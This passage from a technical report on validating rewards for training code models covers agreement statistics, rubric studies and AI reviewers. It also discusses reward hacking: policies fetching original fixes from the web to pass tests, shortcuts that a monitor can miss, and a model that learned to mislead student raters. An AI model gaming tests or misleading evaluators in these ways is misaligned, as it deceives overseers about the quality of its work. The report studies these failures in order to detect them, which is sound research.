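For the simplest tests, kappa is lower than the correlation because it penalizes a large difference in leniency more heavily. Neither measure shows whether the tests or the expert are more lenient, since both would be the same if the two swapped verdicts. Precision and recall show that the simplest tests are more lenient, because they accept everything the expert accepts along with a larger number of solutions that the expert rejects.

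Correlation and kappa also change with the share of correct programs, even when the tests stay the same. Suppose the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and the expert is always right.

| Share of programs that are correct | Identical verdicts | Correlation | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.45 | 33% | 95% |
| 20% | 91% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 70% | 95% |
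| 50% | 93% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 99% | 95% |

If training raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 95%, kappa would fall from 0.85 to 0.61 even though the tests still accepted the same proportions of correct and wrong programs. A developer might wrongly conclude that the tests had become less reliable. It is therefore safer to report the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong programs accepted separately. If the share of wrong programs accepted rises during training, the policy's mistakes have become harder for the tests to catch.

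A low correlation can also hide a rare behaviour that training may make common. *The Verification Horizon* gives an example from software tasks. In 4.3% of attempts, the model fetched a ready-made solution, such as the original fix from the web. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The correlation between fetching a solution and passing was only 0.054 because fetching was so rare, but fetching still earned a higher average reward, so training could reinforce it.

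Pooling programs from different problems can also make the correlation misleading, because GRPO compares only programs written for the same problem. If a policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and the tests and the expert agree on every program, their correlation is 1. But programs for the same problem all get the same reward, so GRPO gives the policy no training signal. A developer should also calculate the agreement within each problem and average the results, as the Qwen team did when it checked an AI evaluator of whole software projects against unit tests.

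Choosing a training reward by how well it ranks models can favour a judge that agrees with people less often on individual comparisons. In the same team's work on web pages, an AI judge scored pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. When the judge ran on Qwen3.6-Max, its ranking of the eight models had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the human ranking, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 36% of individual comparisons. When it ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, the rank correlation was lower, at 0.810, but the agreement was higher, at 40% to 41%. Ties may explain some of the disagreement on individual comparisons.

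The most important measure depends on how the reward will be used. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a developer who filters a large pool of programs mainly needs high precision, because losing some good programs does little harm. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that ranks programs correctly and gives them different scores.

A scoring method that is better at identifying the best program can be worse at identifying the worst, as Ficek and colleagues found on the MBPP exercises with extra tests. A trained reward model, Nemotron4-340B-Reward, ranked the best program first 75.1% of the time, compared with 71.4% for tests written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But it ranked the worst program last only 46.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the tests. The reward model would be the better choice for picking one program to keep, but the tests might be better for GRPO, which also learns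 by making low-scoring programs less likely.

### How far experts agree

Experts given plenty of time can still disagree, mostly because they have different ideas of what counts as a valid program. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied 52 AI-written patches for five bugs in Google's code. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug. Three of the researchers each wrote a rubric for every bug, listing what a valid patch had to do. They then judged all the patches twice, once with their own rubrics and once with a colleague's.

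| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two raters, each with their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One rater, with two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters with the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Changing the rubric altered the verdicts more than changing the rater did. The raters had disagreed about the root cause of a bug, whether to allow unnecessary changes, and requirements that had nothing to do with the output. Some had misunderstood the code. After discussing these cases, they wrote new rubrics to a common template and gave them to three people new to the study. Agreement among the new raters was 0.66 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, compared with 0.31 among the original three using their own rubrics.

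These figures come from a hard sample, because the tests had already removed the plainly wrong patches, on which almost everyone would have agreed. The figures are therefore not comparable with the correlation of 0.63 between different students' ratings of APPS programs. There were also few raters, and they knew what the study was about.

A shared rubric can make experts agree on a questionable verdict. In the study, one rubric for code that read a variable before giving it a value required the fix to set the value where the variable is declared. A patch that set the same value in the constructor, the code that runs when an object is created, could work just as well, but every rater who followed the rubric would have to reject it. Someone who didn't write the rubric should therefore check it for demands that the task doesn't make, and tests that may be too strict need the same check.

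Shi and colleagues later had three raters use checked rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs, and the raters still disagreed about 34 of the patches. The most common reason was that someone had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. The raters settled these cases by discussion but kept their original verdicts so that they could report how often they had agreed. A validation study should also keep the original verdicts, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how reliable one expert's verdict is.

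### The ceiling on agreement with one rater

In the study by Wen and colleagues, the students' judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with the two simplest tests, 0.49 with the full suite and 0.63 with each other. A reward can reach a correlation above 0.63, so the simplest tests are further from the maximum than the small gap between 0.59 and 0.63 suggests.

Suppose each verdict combines an opinion that the students share with an individual error, and that the errors are independent of each other and of the shared opinion. The correlation between two students then equals the share of the variation in their verdicts that comes from the shared opinion. Statisticians call this share the reliability:

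reliability = Var(shared) / (Var(shared) + Var(error)) = 0.63.

A reward that matched the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of √0.63, or 0.79, with a single student. Dividing the observed correlations by this ceiling estimates how well each reward matches the shared opinion:

- simplest tests: 0.59 / 0.79 = 0.74
- full suite: 0.49 / 0.79 = 0.62

This is Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation. The full formula also divides by the square root of the tests' reliability, which is 1 if the tests always give the same result. Researchers in other fields also estimate reliability from correlations. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, uses the correlation between repeated measurements where we used the correlation between two students.

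Squaring the corrected figures shows that the simplest tests account for about 55% of the variation in the students' shared opinion and the full suite for about 38%. Even the simplest tests leave nearly half of that variation unexplained.

The corrected values are less certain than the original ones because they also depend on an estimate of reliability. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a psychology paper, reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. That simulation used much noisier data than the students' ratings, but it shows why a developer should report the uncorrected figures too. Yes-or-no verdicts also don't quite fit the correction's assumptions, because if the shared opinion is that a program is correct, an individual error can only be a rejection.

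### When raters share a blind spot

The correction treats only disagreements between raters as errors. If most raters overlook the same fault, their mistake becomes part of the consensus, and a reward that also overlooks the fault gets credit for agreeing with them.

The 100 invented programs show how large this effect can be. Two timed raters who err independently have a correlation of 0.49, so the ceiling is 0.70. The simplest tests' correlation of 0.68 with one rater rises to 0.98 after correction, even though the expert would reject 28 of the 50 programs that those tests accept. The corrected correlation is high because the raters and the tests both tend to accept programs that are wrong only on edge cases.

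*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) explains that independent errors in two measurements always pull their correlation towards zero, and that the simple correction reverses this effect. Errors shared by both measurements add a correlation of their own, so the simple correction no longer recovers the true value.

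The simplest-tests reward probably makes some of the same errors as the students, since the researchers modelled it on how the students tested programs. Its correlation of 0.59 may therefore already overstate how well it measures correctness, and correcting the figure to 0.74 would overstate it more. The corrected figure is reasonable only as an estimate of how well the reward agrees with what such students tend to think.

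Both experts may miss the same faults, and adding more raters of the same kind would not reveal this. To check for it, a developer can mix programs with known, subtle faults in with the known good ones. If both experts accept many of the faulty programs, their agreement is no reason to trust their verdicts. The developer can also give a third expert several hours to review a small sample.

### Whether the difference is more than chance

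Wen and colleagues don't state how many ratings their correlations are based on. With 250 independent ratings, the 95% intervals would be about 0.50 to 0.67 for the simplest tests and 0.39 to 0.58 for the full suite.

These intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle which reward matches the students better. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, discuss the same problem in machine translation, where researchers often propose a new automatic score because it correlates better with human ratings than an old one. Both scores rate the same translations, so a sample that happens to favour one will often favour the other too. A separate interval for each correlation ignores this. They recommend the Williams test, which uses the correlation between the two scores:

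t = (r₁ − r₂) √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4),

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁² − r₂² + 2r₁₂r₁r₂.

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards' correlations with the raters, r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, and n is the number of programs. The study of the students gives no value for r₁₂, so the table shows results for three assumed values. In the original mix of 100 invented programs, r₁₂ is 0.5.

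| Correlation between the two rewards | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 2.52 | 0.01 |

With 250 ratings, the advantage of the simplest tests would be somewhere between doubtful and fairly convincing. With 500 ratings, one for each program in the main study, t would be about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.5. These calculations treat every rating as independent, but ten students supplied them all and each problem appeared twice, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

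Anyone with the original ratings could allow for this by resampling. They would draw as many problems as the study used, at random with replacement, then recalculate both correlations from all the ratings of those problems and note the difference. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how much the difference varies by chance. Resampling the raters as well would show whether the result depends on two or three of them.

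When Graham and Baldwin tested the differences between correlations in their data for significance, many apparent improvements proved uncertain. For translation from Spanish to English, the score with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. Only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU, the standard score at the time, showed a significant improvement.

A simpler paired test works for yes-or-no verdicts and uses only the programs on which the two rewards disagree. In the invented example, they disagree on 30 programs, and the timed rater agrees with the simplest tests on 21 and with the full suite on nine. If he were equally likely to agree with either, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This test compares how often each reward gives the same verdict as the rater, not how well each correlates with his verdicts.

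### Checking an AI reviewer in the same way

The procedure also works for an AI reviewer that supplements or checks the tests. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubrics for their 115 patches. After discussion, the human raters had agreed that 44 were valid. The model accepted 63, including 41 of those 44.

All 115 patches had passed their tests, but only 38% were valid according to the human consensus. Adding the AI reviewer raised precision from 38% to 65% but rejected three valid patches. The reviewer's kappa with the human consensus was 0.57. On the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75 and precision was 80%. Leaving out the disputed patches would give these better figures, but the policy will still write patches like them during training.

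The rubrics also made a large difference. A model had drafted them from the bug reports and reference fixes, and engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting unnecessary requirements. With the unedited drafts, the AI reviewer's recall fell from 93% to 66%, because some drafts required fixes to resemble the reference.

*The Verification Horizon* describes an AI agent that rates tasks and tests instead of programs. The agent explores a software project and decides whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. The Qwen team compared its decisions with those of human annotators.

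| What the agent could use | Clear description: precision / recall (%) | Tests match description: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task, project and tests | 95.5 / 92.2 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
| The same, with worked examples | 100.0 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 78.7 |
| The same, with examples and the reference fix | 100.0 / 83.1 | 75.9 / 87.2 |

The agent was good at recognising clear descriptions but less reliable at judging the tests. Even when it had the most information, about a quarter of the tests it approved did not match the description, according to the annotators. The percentages in the right-hand column are consistent with a benchmark of 47 well-matched tasks, of which the agent found 41 in the last row while wrongly approving another 13. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for its precision is roughly 63% to 85%, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

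This kind of agent can help a developer find bad tests before training. The developer would still need experts to rate the programs that the approved tests accept, because agreement with people about task quality does not show that a reward agrees with experts about programs.

### Whether a fixed reward can stay valid

The Qwen team's main argument is that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Every automatic check captures only part of what people want, and a stronger policy finds more ways to satisfy the check without doing the rest, so developers must keep rebuilding it. If this is right, they will also have to repeat any validation study as the policy improves.

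Taken literally, the claim is too strong. If a function takes two whole numbers from 1 to 100, a suite of 10,000 tests can cover every possible input. As long as the policy couldn't tamper with the tests, the suite would measure correct output exactly, however capable the policy became. Eventually every program would pass and the reward would no longer provide a training signal, but only because the policy had learned the task. The claim can therefore apply only to rewards that don't check everything, which in practice is almost all of them. *The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as required. That rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it doesn't show that an imperfect one gets worse as the policy improves.

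The team's main experimental evidence comes from training a model on software tasks. Without monitoring, the model's test results stayed high late in training, but a growing share of its passes came from shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. The researchers added a monitor that lowered the reward when it detected a shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts, and the researchers added any new kind of shortcut it found to the monitor's list.

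| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor (%) | With monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the model that used shortcuts. This is good evidence that a test-based reward can lose its value during training. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the monitor that counted the shortcuts was also used to train the second model to avoid the ones it detected. Any shortcut the monitor missed would count as a proper pass.

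The experiment also compared an updated monitor with no monitor. The team would have needed a third run, with a monitor that was never updated, to show that the updates were necessary.

Other results suggest that some fixed rewards keep working for at least the length of a training run. In the study with student raters, a fixed full-suite reward raised correctness. Zhang's small models got about the same share of their reward from disputed programs at the end of training as at the start. *The Verification Horizon* itself compares fixed judges for web pages. Judges that used only code and screenshots encouraged the model to write longer and longer code, but a judge that clicked through the pages did not, and it led to better test scores. None of these runs covered the years of policy improvement that the argument is about.

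Theory supports the more limited claim that a fixed reward can remain useful while the policy stays close enough to the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* calls a reward hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. This can happen even when the two rewards are positively correlated at the start. However, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an earlier result that guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward if training also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the policy has to stay.

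Changing the reward can also help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a reward repaired with feedback does at least as well as the reference policy. But this is a low standard for a developer. The model that learned to mislead students would meet it on correctness alone, because its correctness barely changed and did not fall.

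The evidence is therefore stronger for repeating the validation as the policy changes than for replacing the reward on a schedule. Developers can reduce the amount of expert review needed by keeping a stricter set of tests out of the reward and running it on a sample of programs throughout training. If the share of rewarded programs that fail the stricter tests rises, experts should review the programs again. They should also review some programs that pass both sets, since the policy may have learned to produce a fault that neither set detects.
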